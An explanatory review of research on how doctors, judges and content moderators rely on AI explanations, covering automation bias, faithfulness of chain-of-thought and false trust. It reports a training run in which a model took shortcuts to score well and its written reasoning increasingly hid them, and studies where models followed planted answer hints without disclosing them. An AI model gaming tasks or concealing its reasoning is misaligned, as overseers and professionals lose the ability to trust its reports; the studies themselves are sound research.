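# Risks to professional judgement in medicine, law and content moderation from adopting AI explanations uncritically

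## AI explanations and the three professions that use them

Doctors, judges and content moderators increasingly use AI systems that give advice on a case and explain it. A clinical tool may propose a diagnosis and cite a guideline, a legal tool may propose an outcome and set out the law behind it, and a platform's review tool may recommend removing a post and name the rule it breaks. The professional still makes the decision and is responsible for it. But the explanation can be fluent and wrong, and a professional who adopts it without testing it may decide worse than they would have alone. The same tools also correct many human errors, and the harm and the benefit often appear in the same study.

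In a dermatology study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, such as a short case that required telling two forms of rosacea apart. After the doctor picked an answer, the screen showed the answer from CORA, an AI system the researchers had built, beside passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. The doctor marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed the original choice. In 48 decisions, the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they saw no support for CORA's answer in the passages, but gave it up in 15 of the 23 where they judged that at least one passage supported it.

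No source can prove a wrong answer, but a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without proving the point, and the doctors did not reliably tell the difference. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which passages looked convincing, so a doctor who was already wavering may have read them more generously. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved and one got worse. Some of that gain may have come from reconsidering the answers, since no group did so without CORA.

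### What counts as an AI explanation

CORA runs on a **large language model** (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train an LLM on a vast body of text to predict, fragment by fragment, how a text continues, then train it further to give useful answers. The model generates its answers and its reasons by the same process. If a user asks for a verdict and then for the grounds, the model generates grounds that fit the verdict it has already given. If it writes out its steps first, in what researchers call a chain of thought, those steps can influence the answer because the model generates the answer from text that includes them. Neither procedure derives the stated reasons by inspecting the computation inside the model. A **hallucination**, meaning false content that an AI system presents as fact, can look exactly like a true statement, which is how non-existent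 court cases have ended up in rulings.

A written rationale of this kind is one form of **AI explanation**, a term that covers whatever an AI system offers as the reason for its advice. An older form is the highlight, which marks the parts of the input that most affected the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to produce highlights. The simplest is to delete or mask one word of the input at a time, measure how much the output changes, and colour the words that change it most. Software can treat regions of an image in much the same way and lay a heatmap over a scan. The viewer still has to work out why a highlighted region mattered. For example, a bright patch over a lung nodule does not reveal whether the nodule's edge or its size drove the result.

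Risk scores come with even less explanation. A court may receive a number for the likelihood that a defendant will reoffend, and a radiologist may receive a BI-RADS category, the standard grade of suspicion on a mammogram. A score is advice, not a reason, but people treat it as evidence, and it can mislead them without any argument. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI category. Among very experienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the category was wrong.

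Cited sources look like the easiest form of explanation to check. To produce them, CORA uses one model to plan a search of a medical library and retrieve the 50 passages closest in meaning to the question. The model checks whether these suffice and, if not, searches again, up to three rounds in all. The ten best passages go to a second model, which is instructed to answer from them alone and list the ones it used. Most of this process selects for closeness of topic, but the citations still carry information about whether the answer is right. Chanda and colleagues found that CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the doctors who rated a question saw support in at least one citation, and 65.8% otherwise. A doctor is therefore sensible to give weight to a source that appears to support the answer, but will still go wrong in some cases where the source only seems to settle the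 question.

### Plausible, correct and faithful

Three properties of an explanation are easy to confuse. An explanation is **plausible** if its reader finds it coherent and convincing. It is **correct** if its claims about the case are true and support the answer. It is **faithful** if it describes what actually produced the AI's answer. Sun adds **utility**, which is whether the explanation helps people do what they are trying to do, such as decide more accurately.

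In an invented example, a user posts a complaint that a stranger shouted a religious slur at her, and she quotes the slur. A moderation system recommends removal "because the post attacks people for their religion", but the slur alone triggered the recommendation. The rationale is plausible because a moderator skimming the post will see the slur and agree. It is incorrect because the author is the target of the abuse, and unfaithful because the system did not base its recommendation on any assessment of who was attacking whom. If the same slur appeared in a post that did attack believers, the same rationale would be correct but still unfaithful. A faithful explanation for the first post would have been "the post contains this word", which a moderator could easily see is a poor reason to remove it.

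That last explanation would have helped the moderator most, although it is the least impressive. Of the three properties, a reader can judge only plausibility from the explanation itself. Checking correctness requires going back to the case, and checking faithfulness requires tests on the system that no doctor, judge or moderator can run at a desk.

### Relying too much and too little

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, including when other evidence contradicts it. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), the danger is greatest when the operator is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found automation bias in its purest form in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent,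 though the results suggested that it made the errors more severe.

Automation bias is a tendency, whereas **overreliance** is the behaviour of following AI advice when it is wrong. The opposite, **underreliance**, is rejecting AI advice when it is right, which also harms patients and litigants. CORA's users did both. When their initial answer was wrong and CORA's was right, they switched to CORA's 64.3% of the time. When their initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they kept their own 64.6% of the time. They therefore ended up with the wrong answer in about a third of each kind of case.

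Two rates make it possible to compare such results across studies. The **following rate**, written *a*, is the share of cases with correct AI advice in which the person decides correctly. The **recovery rate**, written *r*, is the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the person still decides correctly. The counts that Chanda and colleagues give are enough to work out both:

| | Decisions | Doctor right before seeing the advice | Doctor right afterwards |
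|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%, the following rate) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%, the recovery rate) |

The overall gain of nearly 12 percentage points includes a loss of 18 points on the questions that CORA got wrong. In 44 of the 92 decisions on those questions, the doctor's initial answer was also wrong, and none of the 44 ended with a correct answer.

**Deskilling** is the loss of a professional's own ability through reliance on a tool. A doctor can overrely on a tool in a single case within a minute, but deskilling takes months or years, so an hour-long experiment cannot detect it. It also erodes the knowledge that the professional would need to recover.

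### Doctors, judges and moderators

A doctor decides what is wrong with a patient, which test to order next and how to treat. The doctor justifies these decisions to the patient and in the record, usually in a few lines. Time is short but not negligible. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), doctors working with an AI system spent between ten and twelve minutes on each written case. Medicine also has the best feedback of the three professions, because a biopsy result, a persistent fever or a colleague's second reading of a scan can show whether the doctor was right. But the doctor doesn't learn of a mistake when the patient recovers despite the wrong treatment or goes to another hospital.

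Judges decide on bail, guilt, sentence and liability, and for most important decisions they must give reasons that the losing side can challenge in a higher court. They may have minutes to decide at a bail hearing or months for a reserved judgment. Appeals are good at catching mistakes that are visible in the stated reasons, such as a misread statute. They are much weaker on findings of fact, because higher courts tend to defer to the judge who heard the evidence, and many decisions are never appealed. There is also no test that can confirm a sentence was right in the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. A judge may learn that a released defendant committed another offence, but cannot learn what a detained one would have done. Judges can also adopt an AI rationale unusually easily, because it already has the form of the reasons they must give.

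Content moderators decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules and whether to leave it up, label it, remove it or suspend the account. They justify the decision by citing a rule, often in a short notice to the user, and may have only seconds for a simple item. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, report that reviewers are often overwhelmed by the number of cases and struggle to apply complicated policies consistently. LLMs ease this burden by summarising long evidence, such as video transcripts or comment threads, and by drafting the policy-based explanation. But if the same system supplies both the summary and the explanation, checking one against the other does little to verify the decision.

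Mistakes in moderation are also the hardest to find. A user may appeal, or an auditor may re-examine a sample, but the moderator who made the decision often doesn't hear the outcome. Sometimes there is no clear standard for judging the decision. Kath and colleagues cite work in which human annotators agreed only moderately on whether subtly toxic statements were harmful. Their survey also reports that LLMs err in consistent directions, some flagging too little abuse and others too much. Moderators who adopt a model's advice would all err in the same direction as the model.

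### How often current models are wrong

Current models are often right, and frequently more often than the people they advise. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI system alone scored 87%. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%. After doctors in the second group consulted the system, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The system was a customised GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

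Models vary greatly in what they do when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks them factual questions in fields that include health and law, and publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it should have declined. The October figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

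| Model | Month (2026) | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

The 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, not among all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, with 79% of questions right. Its net score of 67 (correct answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions) implies about 12 wrong answers in a hundred, which is more than half of the 21 it failed to get right. Gemini 4 Argon got only 48% right but gave a wrong answer to about 2% of all questions, so it may be the safer model for a professional who cannot easily verify an answer. The test is harder than ordinary work because the firm has removed the questions that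 most models could answer. The rates can also change quickly between models. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92% to 51% between one OpenAI flagship and the next.

When a model is highly accurate, people find it hard to keep checking its predictions. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or about one in 44. A pathologist who carefully checked every prediction would, on average, find about 43 correct ones for each error. Few people keep that up through a long shift, and a hospital that bought the system to save time has little reason to ask them to.

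### Kinds of evidence

Benchmarks like the one above measure the model, not what professionals do with its advice. To study that, researchers mostly use the **vignette study**, in which professionals decide written, usually fictitious, cases. Because the researchers know the right answer and can plant errors, a randomised vignette study can show that wrong advice caused a worse decision. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes one in which 44 doctors could consult ChatGPT suggestions, and one group's suggestions contained deliberate mistakes. Vignette studies are less realistic than practice because nobody gets hurt, and planted errors may be more frequent or easier to spot than natural ones. Studies that rely on the AI's own errors avoid the problems of planted ones but collect few errors, as the 48 decisions in the dermatology experiment illustrate. Field studies observe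 real patients, defendants or posts and can detect slow effects such as deskilling, but they seldom establish what the professional would have decided without the tool. Court rulings and disciplinary records prove that a particular failure happened and often document how, but they can't show how often it happens because they contain only the failures that somebody noticed.

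## Why a plausible but wrong explanation can change an expert's decision

In the dermatology experiment, some doctors gave up correct answers that they had committed to before seeing CORA's advice. At least five mechanisms could explain why an expert would do this. They can operate together, but they lead to different predictions, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

### Five mechanisms

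Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. A radiologist who sees "probably benign" on the screen before examining the scan may check only whether the scan fits that label. If anchoring is at work, advice should influence experts much more when they see it before forming their own view. The reasons given for the advice should matter little, because the answer alone is enough to anchor them.

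The evidence on both points is mixed. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation (a heatmap or a written rationale), and could change their answer each time. Accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Anchoring predicts that the whole gain would come from the bare answer, but so does sensible reliance on a system that the researchers had described as about 76% accurate. The dermatology result fits anchoring badly. The doctors should have anchored on their own first answer, but they often dropped it when a cited passage seemed to support CORA. Everett and colleagues also found only a small difference between doctors who saw the AI's analysis first and those who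 saw it second. However, their system was usually right, so the study is a weak test of how strongly wrong advice influences doctors.

Fluency, the ease with which people can read and follow a text, may be a second reason. People tend to take it as a sign of truth, which is reasonable with human colleagues, since those who explain a case clearly often understand it. It is a much less reliable sign with an LLM, which can write equally smooth prose for right and wrong answers. In the puzzle experiment, average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed when the AI's answer appeared (3.66 before, 3.61 after). It rose to 3.81 only when the explanation appeared, although the explanation did not make people more accurate.

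*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that more persuasive wording does not always make people more likely to follow an AI. In the study, 320 people recruited online predicted from a short profile whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. People followed the AI more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but the extreme wording brought no further increase, and accuracy did not change in any condition. The result is weaker evidence against the idea that fluency drives acceptance, because the neutral text was already fluent and the extreme version contained exaggerations that may have put readers off. A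 cleaner test would keep the content fixed and vary only how easy it is to read.

The third mechanism is crowding out. A reason for one option directs attention to the evidence for it, and the case for the others never comes to mind. A doctor who reads a good argument for pneumonia starts noticing everything in the chart that fits pneumonia. If so, an argument against the AI's answer should help people catch errors even if they can't verify either argument. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge whether an AI had correctly solved very hard science and mathematics problems, half of which it had got wrong.

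| What participants saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw the counterargument rejected fewer right answers than the group that saw no explanation, which suggests that it did not merely make them suspicious. But each figure rests on only about a hundred judgements, so even the 11-point gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be chance. The participants also weren't experts. An experienced doctor can recall some of the missing alternatives, so crowding out may be weaker among experts. Evaluative AI, a design that gives arguments for and against several options and recommends none, also aims to keep alternatives in view.

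Sometimes a professional accepts advice because testing it isn't worth the trouble. A check makes sense when

*q* · *d* · *L* > *c*

where *q* is how likely the professional thinks the advice is to be wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the harm that catching it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking. At the error rate in the lung pathology trial, a five-minute check of every case would take 220 minutes for each error it met, so skipping it can be a reasonable response to a good system. An explanation may change the calculation in either direction. It lowers *c* if it points to the line in the record that settles the question. But if it only looks thorough, it lowers *q*, because the reader feels that somebody has already done the checking.

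If people accept wrong explanations mainly because checking takes time and effort, they should catch more errors when an explanation makes checking easy. Cohen and colleagues found this with law-school admission questions, where everything needed to test the argument is on the page. Overreliance should also become more frequent under time pressure, but the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* found no such increase, which is evidence against effort as the main cause, at least in that setting. Spending more time does not guarantee a better check either. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, participants took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations but were no more accurate.

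Finally, professionals may rely too much on a tool because they feel that responsibility is shared. A doctor who follows a tool that the hospital bought may feel that part of the blame for a mistake will fall elsewhere, and can use the tool's explanation to justify the decision in the record. If so, overreliance should fall when professionals know that they alone will have to defend the decision. But it could also rise, because a doctor who rejects advice that turns out to be right leaves a record of having ignored a warning. None of these experiments varied who would take the blame, but they do show that overreliance can occur without shared blame. Palod and colleagues paid participants for each correct judgement, and Cohen and colleagues paid theirs for each puzzle solved. Nobody else answered for the result, yet people in both experiments accepted many wrong answers. Shared responsibility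 may still add to the problem in a hospital or a moderation team, where several people handle the same case.

### What an explanation can leave out

A reader can check every sentence of an explanation and still miss the error, because the explanation may omit what determined the answer. Suppose a tool advises a judge to detain a defendant, citing a missed court date and the lack of a fixed address. The judge confirms both in the file, but that check will not reveal whether the defendant's postcode was the deciding factor.

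In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what a faithful explanation requires. Changing a stated step should be able to change the answer. The answer should depend only on the stated steps, and those steps should include every critical factor. They should also be logically sound, although Barez and colleagues accept that a model can faithfully report bad reasoning. They describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards, picking an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

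The same thing can happen with medical questions. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models got between 86% and 92% right. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

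These models date from 2025, and a line that announces the correct answer is cruder than anything in a normal patient file. Deferring to such a line is also partly reasonable for a model trained to follow instructions. The realistic equivalent is a referral letter that suggests a diagnosis. If a doctor pastes the letter into the tool, the tool may return the same diagnosis with full clinical reasons but without mentioning the letter. The result looks like a second opinion, even though it is partly based on the diagnosis in the letter.

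Researchers disagree about how much such tests prove. Barez and colleagues cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that the tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and they agree that an explanation need not report every internal computation. They still regard any notable degree of unfaithfulness as dangerous.

Another kind of test removes the reasons a model gives for its answer and checks whether the answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models, five of them open-weight, to answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts that mattered. They then removed each named concept from the question in turn and asked again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time, and less often when the original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). In a similar test by Afolabi and colleagues, removing the material behind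 a single reasoning step changed the answer about 10% of the time.

Those percentages look worse than they are. If a patient has three findings and any two are enough for the diagnosis, removing one does not change the answer, even if the model used all three. A well-supported answer should stay the same when one finding is removed, which may be why the correct answers looked less faithful. Bolla and colleagues present the test as a measure of how sensitive the output is, not as a view of the model's inner workings. The safer conclusion is that a listed reason may or may not have affected the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that even a correct and complete answer does not settle whether it did.

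Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which a model took shortcuts to score well on tasks without doing them properly. The training process had access to the model's written reasoning, so it could influence what the model wrote there. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

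The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so a hospital can't use the figures to estimate how often its own tool omits something important. But anyone who had judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving.

An explanation that doesn't reflect how the tool reached its answer is still useful to a professional deciding one case if it is correct and the professional can verify that it settles the case. Faithfulness matters more when the professional uses the explanation to judge the tool. A doctor who sees careful reasoning about kidney function will expect the tool to handle the next patient with failing kidneys, but that expectation is unfounded if the reasoning had no influence on the answer. Researchers make this inference too. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods. It classified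 14 of the 35 medical papers, and 3 of the 13 in law and finance, as relying on the written reasoning as an account of how the model had reached its answer.

### When explanations help on average

An explanation can make people accept more right answers and more wrong ones at the same time. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the following rate *a* applies to those cases and the recovery rate *r* to the rest. Therefore

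accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*r*

For the dermatology experiment, this gives 0.875 × 0.896 + 0.125 × 0.337, or 82.6%, which matches the average that Chanda and colleagues reported.

Now compare the same advice with and without explanations. Write *a*₀ and *r*₀ for the rates without them and *a*₁ and *r*₁ for the rates with them. Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives

*p*·(*a*₁ − *a*₀) + (1 − *p*)·(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

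With Δ for "change in", explanations raise accuracy exactly when

*p*·Δ*a* + (1 − *p*)·Δ*r* > 0

This assumes *p* stays the same. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy often improves, which adds Δ*p*·(*a*₁ − *r*₁) to the total.

Take an invented tool that is right in 90% of cases and gives yes-or-no advice. Explanations raise the following rate from 0.80 to 0.95 and lower the recovery rate from 0.60 to 0.30. In 1,000 cases, this happens:

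| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, professional right | 720 | 855 |
| AI right, professional wrong | 180 | 45 |
| AI wrong, professional right | 60 | 30 |
| AI wrong, professional wrong | 40 | 70 |
| **All correct decisions** | **780** | **885** |

Accuracy rises from 78% to 88.5%, which is a large improvement, but uncaught AI errors also rise from 4% to 7% of all cases. In every 1,000 cases, experts wrongly reject good advice 135 fewer times but miss 30 more AI errors. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the benefit far outweighs the harm. The harm is greater if an uncaught error is more than four and a half times as harmful as a wrongly rejected piece of good advice. That could easily be so if the AI's errors are missed cancers and the rejected advice would only have spared some patients an extra test.

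Some people may also miss out on the gain. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases belong to a group on which the AI is right only 40% of the time, such as patients with a rare disease or posts in a dialect that the model handles poorly. If professionals respond to explanations in the same way there, accuracy in that group falls from 68% to 56%. Overall accuracy still rises to 88.5%, because 117 more of the other 900 cases go right, so nobody will see the harm unless results for the group are reported separately. Under these assumptions, explanations improve accuracy only when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, since they lower the recovery rate by twice as much as they raise the following rate.

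Real explanations may be more favourable than this. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, an argument for the AI's answer raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and cut detection of wrong ones by only 3.8. If those figures held elsewhere, the argument would produce more correct judgements overall whenever the AI was right more than about 22% of the time. Showing arguments both for and against the answer improved both rates, so it would help at any level of AI accuracy. Above an AI accuracy of about 64%, however, the one-sided argument would help more, because the extra right answers accepted would outnumber the extra errors missed. The samples are too small for either threshold to be precise, but a design that catches more errors can still produce lower average accuracy, so a hospital or platform has to decide which matters more.

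### Automation or ordinary misinformation?

The harm from wrong AI advice may be just the ordinary effect of wrong information, an issue that Zwaan and colleagues raised in their reply to a trial with doctors. A wrong suggestion from a senior colleague or a misleading referral letter can also turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one. An experiment that compares wrong AI advice with correct AI advice, or with none, can prove that the wrong advice caused worse decisions, but not that it mattered that the advice came from a machine.

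Several of the mechanisms favour the ordinary explanation because they don't depend on the advice coming from a machine. Anchoring requires only an earlier answer, and crowding out requires only a one-sided reason. A busy doctor also has little time to check a colleague's reasoning. Automation could still have an effect of its own, because professionals may think of software as consistent and impartial, or feel less responsible for a decision that it recommended. An LLM may also give a wrong answer without any sign of doubt, whereas an unsure colleague may hesitate or say "I'd want to look that up".

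To separate the two, researchers could show professionals the same advice, some of it right and some wrong, under different labels. One group would read that an AI system wrote it, another that an experienced colleague did, and a third would decide without advice. Both labels would come with the same stated accuracy, so that people would not follow the AI more just because they thought it was right more often. If wrong advice lowered the share of correct decisions equally under both labels, the ordinary explanation would be enough. A lower recovery rate under the AI label would point to automation, unless the following rate rose enough to suggest that people were just more willing to accept anything from an AI.

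Changing the label on an explanation tests only the effect of what readers believe about its source. To learn whether AI prose is itself more misleading, researchers would also need wrong explanations written by real doctors or lawyers, and would have to show both kinds of text under both labels. They might find, for example, that AI explanations mislead people more even when readers think a colleague wrote them. The dermatology experiment had 92 wrong-advice decisions in all, but detecting a ten-point difference between two conditions would take about 400 in each if recovery rates are near 50%, and more if each participant makes several.

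Even if wrong advice from an AI and from a colleague were equally persuasive, their total effects could differ. A doctor who asks a colleague about one case in 20 but consults an AI on every case will receive more wrong advice from the AI, unless its error rate is at most a twentieth of the colleague's. The doctor will also receive far more correct advice from the AI.

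## Experiments comparing AI advice with and without an explanation

Researchers measure what an explanation adds by giving one group an AI's answers and another group answers with explanations. Comparing explained advice with no advice doesn't isolate the explanation's effect, because the answer alone may account for the whole gain. Most of these experiments used students or people recruited online. Two used doctors, and none used judges or content moderators, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to written explanations than of what happens in a clinic or courtroom.

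### Law-school questions

The strongest evidence that explanations help people catch errors comes from an experiment by Cohen and colleagues using questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The 80 participants were university students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, not lawyers. Each answered ten hard logical-reasoning questions with four options and earned money for every right answer. The researchers chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly, and they did not alter its answers.

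Twenty participants saw only the model's answer. Three other groups of twenty also saw an LLM explanation, an explanation written by human experts, or the probability the model gave each option.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Following rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
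| LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI was right on 60% of the questions. People shown only its answer accepted 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones, which gives an overall accuracy of 48.5% (0.60 × 0.625 + 0.40 × 0.275). With the LLM explanation, those rates were 89.2% and 47.5%, which gives 72.5% (0.60 × 0.892 + 0.40 × 0.475). Both results match the reported figures. Of the 24-point gain, 16 points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. If the explanations had only made people more compliant, they would have corrected fewer wrong answers. The group with LLM explanations was the only one to beat the AI's own score of 60%.

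The gain partly reflects how badly the comparison group did. Participants who saw only the AI's answer would have scored 60% by copying it every time, and their recovery rate was barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. The recovery rates are also based on just 80 decisions per group, of which 22 were right without an explanation and 38 with one. Those decisions concerned only four AI errors, so one obviously flawed explanation could account for much of the difference. Even the best group failed to correct the AI in more than half of its decisions.

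The explanations were also unusual in covering every option. Cohen and colleagues had asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each, so participants read something about the right answer even when the model had chosen a wrong one. A tool that gives only the case for its own recommendation provides the reader with less information.

The same team's experiment with 100 students and visual puzzles showed no such benefit. The AI was again right 60% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 24.6% without AI to between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, but no form of explanation did reliably better than the AI's answer alone. Participants given LLM explanations accepted 84.2% of the right answers but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones, the lowest correction rate of any group, although chance could explain the differences between groups.

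### More reliance without better decisions

Explanations increased reliance but not accuracy in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues on student grades and incomes. The experiment had eight groups of 40 people recruited online, and each person judged 20 profiles with predictions from GPT-4o. The model was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the wording. The type of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the AI. The differences in accuracy were no larger than chance would often produce (p = 0.44).

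Following an AI that is usually right apparently didn't produce the small gain in accuracy one would expect, because people began following wrong predictions more often too, by at least as much as they did right ones. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it is only suggestive. The explanations brought no gain even though participants found out after every decision whether they had been right, which is better feedback than most judges or moderators get.

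In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that an LLM explanation made people rely more on an AI's advice, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten of them. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or an LLM explanation. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 8.6 points with the prediction alone and by 13.4 with an LLM explanation added. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points with the prediction alone and by 21.1 with the explanation. Because the AI was usually right, the average gain was still larger with the explanation, at 7.7 points against 4.8.

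The misleading explanations presented ambiguous features as if they clearly met the criteria for melanoma, and rarely included invented details. For one harmless but irregular mole, the explanation was that the two halves did not match. A lay reader could look at the photograph, see that this was true and accept the wrong diagnosis.

One field experiment came closer to professional work. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-expert screeners evaluated 48 real entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. Some worked without AI, some saw an LLM's recommendation to pass or reject the entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers judged the decisions against those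 of a separate expert panel.

The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to decide as it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They made better decisions than evaluators without AI, but those who also saw a rationale did no better than those who saw only the recommendation. In the 2026 version, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the recommendation improved decisions only when it came without an explanation. Evaluators who read a rationale followed more of the AI's rejections, including wrong ones, and so turned down more proposals that the panel would have advanced.

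The versions differ on whether explained advice was better than none, but in neither did the explanation improve on the recommendation alone. According to the summary in Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), the researchers attribute the rejections to people giving negative information more weight and finding a rejection easier to justify. A moderator deciding whether to remove a post may have a similar tendency, though the experiment did not test that. The benchmark was also only the panel's opinion, and nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

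### Arguments about common sense

An argument can change people's judgement even on everyday matters. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online in the United States to rate how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against. Its argument against the bedroom was that many people share one.

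The researchers collected 3,000 ratings on 100 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They compared these ratings with those from an earlier study in which people saw no argument, so some of the changes may reflect differences between the two groups of raters.

| Change in average rating | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
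| Argument against it | −1.39 and −1.08 | −0.49 and −0.45 |
| Both arguments | −0.75 and −0.65 | +0.05 and −0.17 |

In each cell, the first figure is for questions about social situations and the second is for general common sense. A supporting argument made wrong answers look better and right answers look worse. On the social questions, it cut the average gap between right and wrong answers from 1.76 points to 1.03. Palta and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt an obvious fact when somebody argues for it.

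The last row of the table suggests a risk in designs that present both sides. Seeing the two arguments together hardly changed raters' views of wrong answers but made right answers seem considerably less plausible to them. However, the raters were not making decisions and no AI had recommended an answer, so the experiment measures how arguments affect opinion, not how often people follow advice.

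### False trust

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of the answers a person accepts that are wrong. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates online. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, from DeepSeek R1, an LLM that writes out its reasoning. The experiment tested the answer alone, the two kinds of argument already described, the model's full written reasoning, and a summary of that reasoning.

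| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Full reasoning | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 40.9% |

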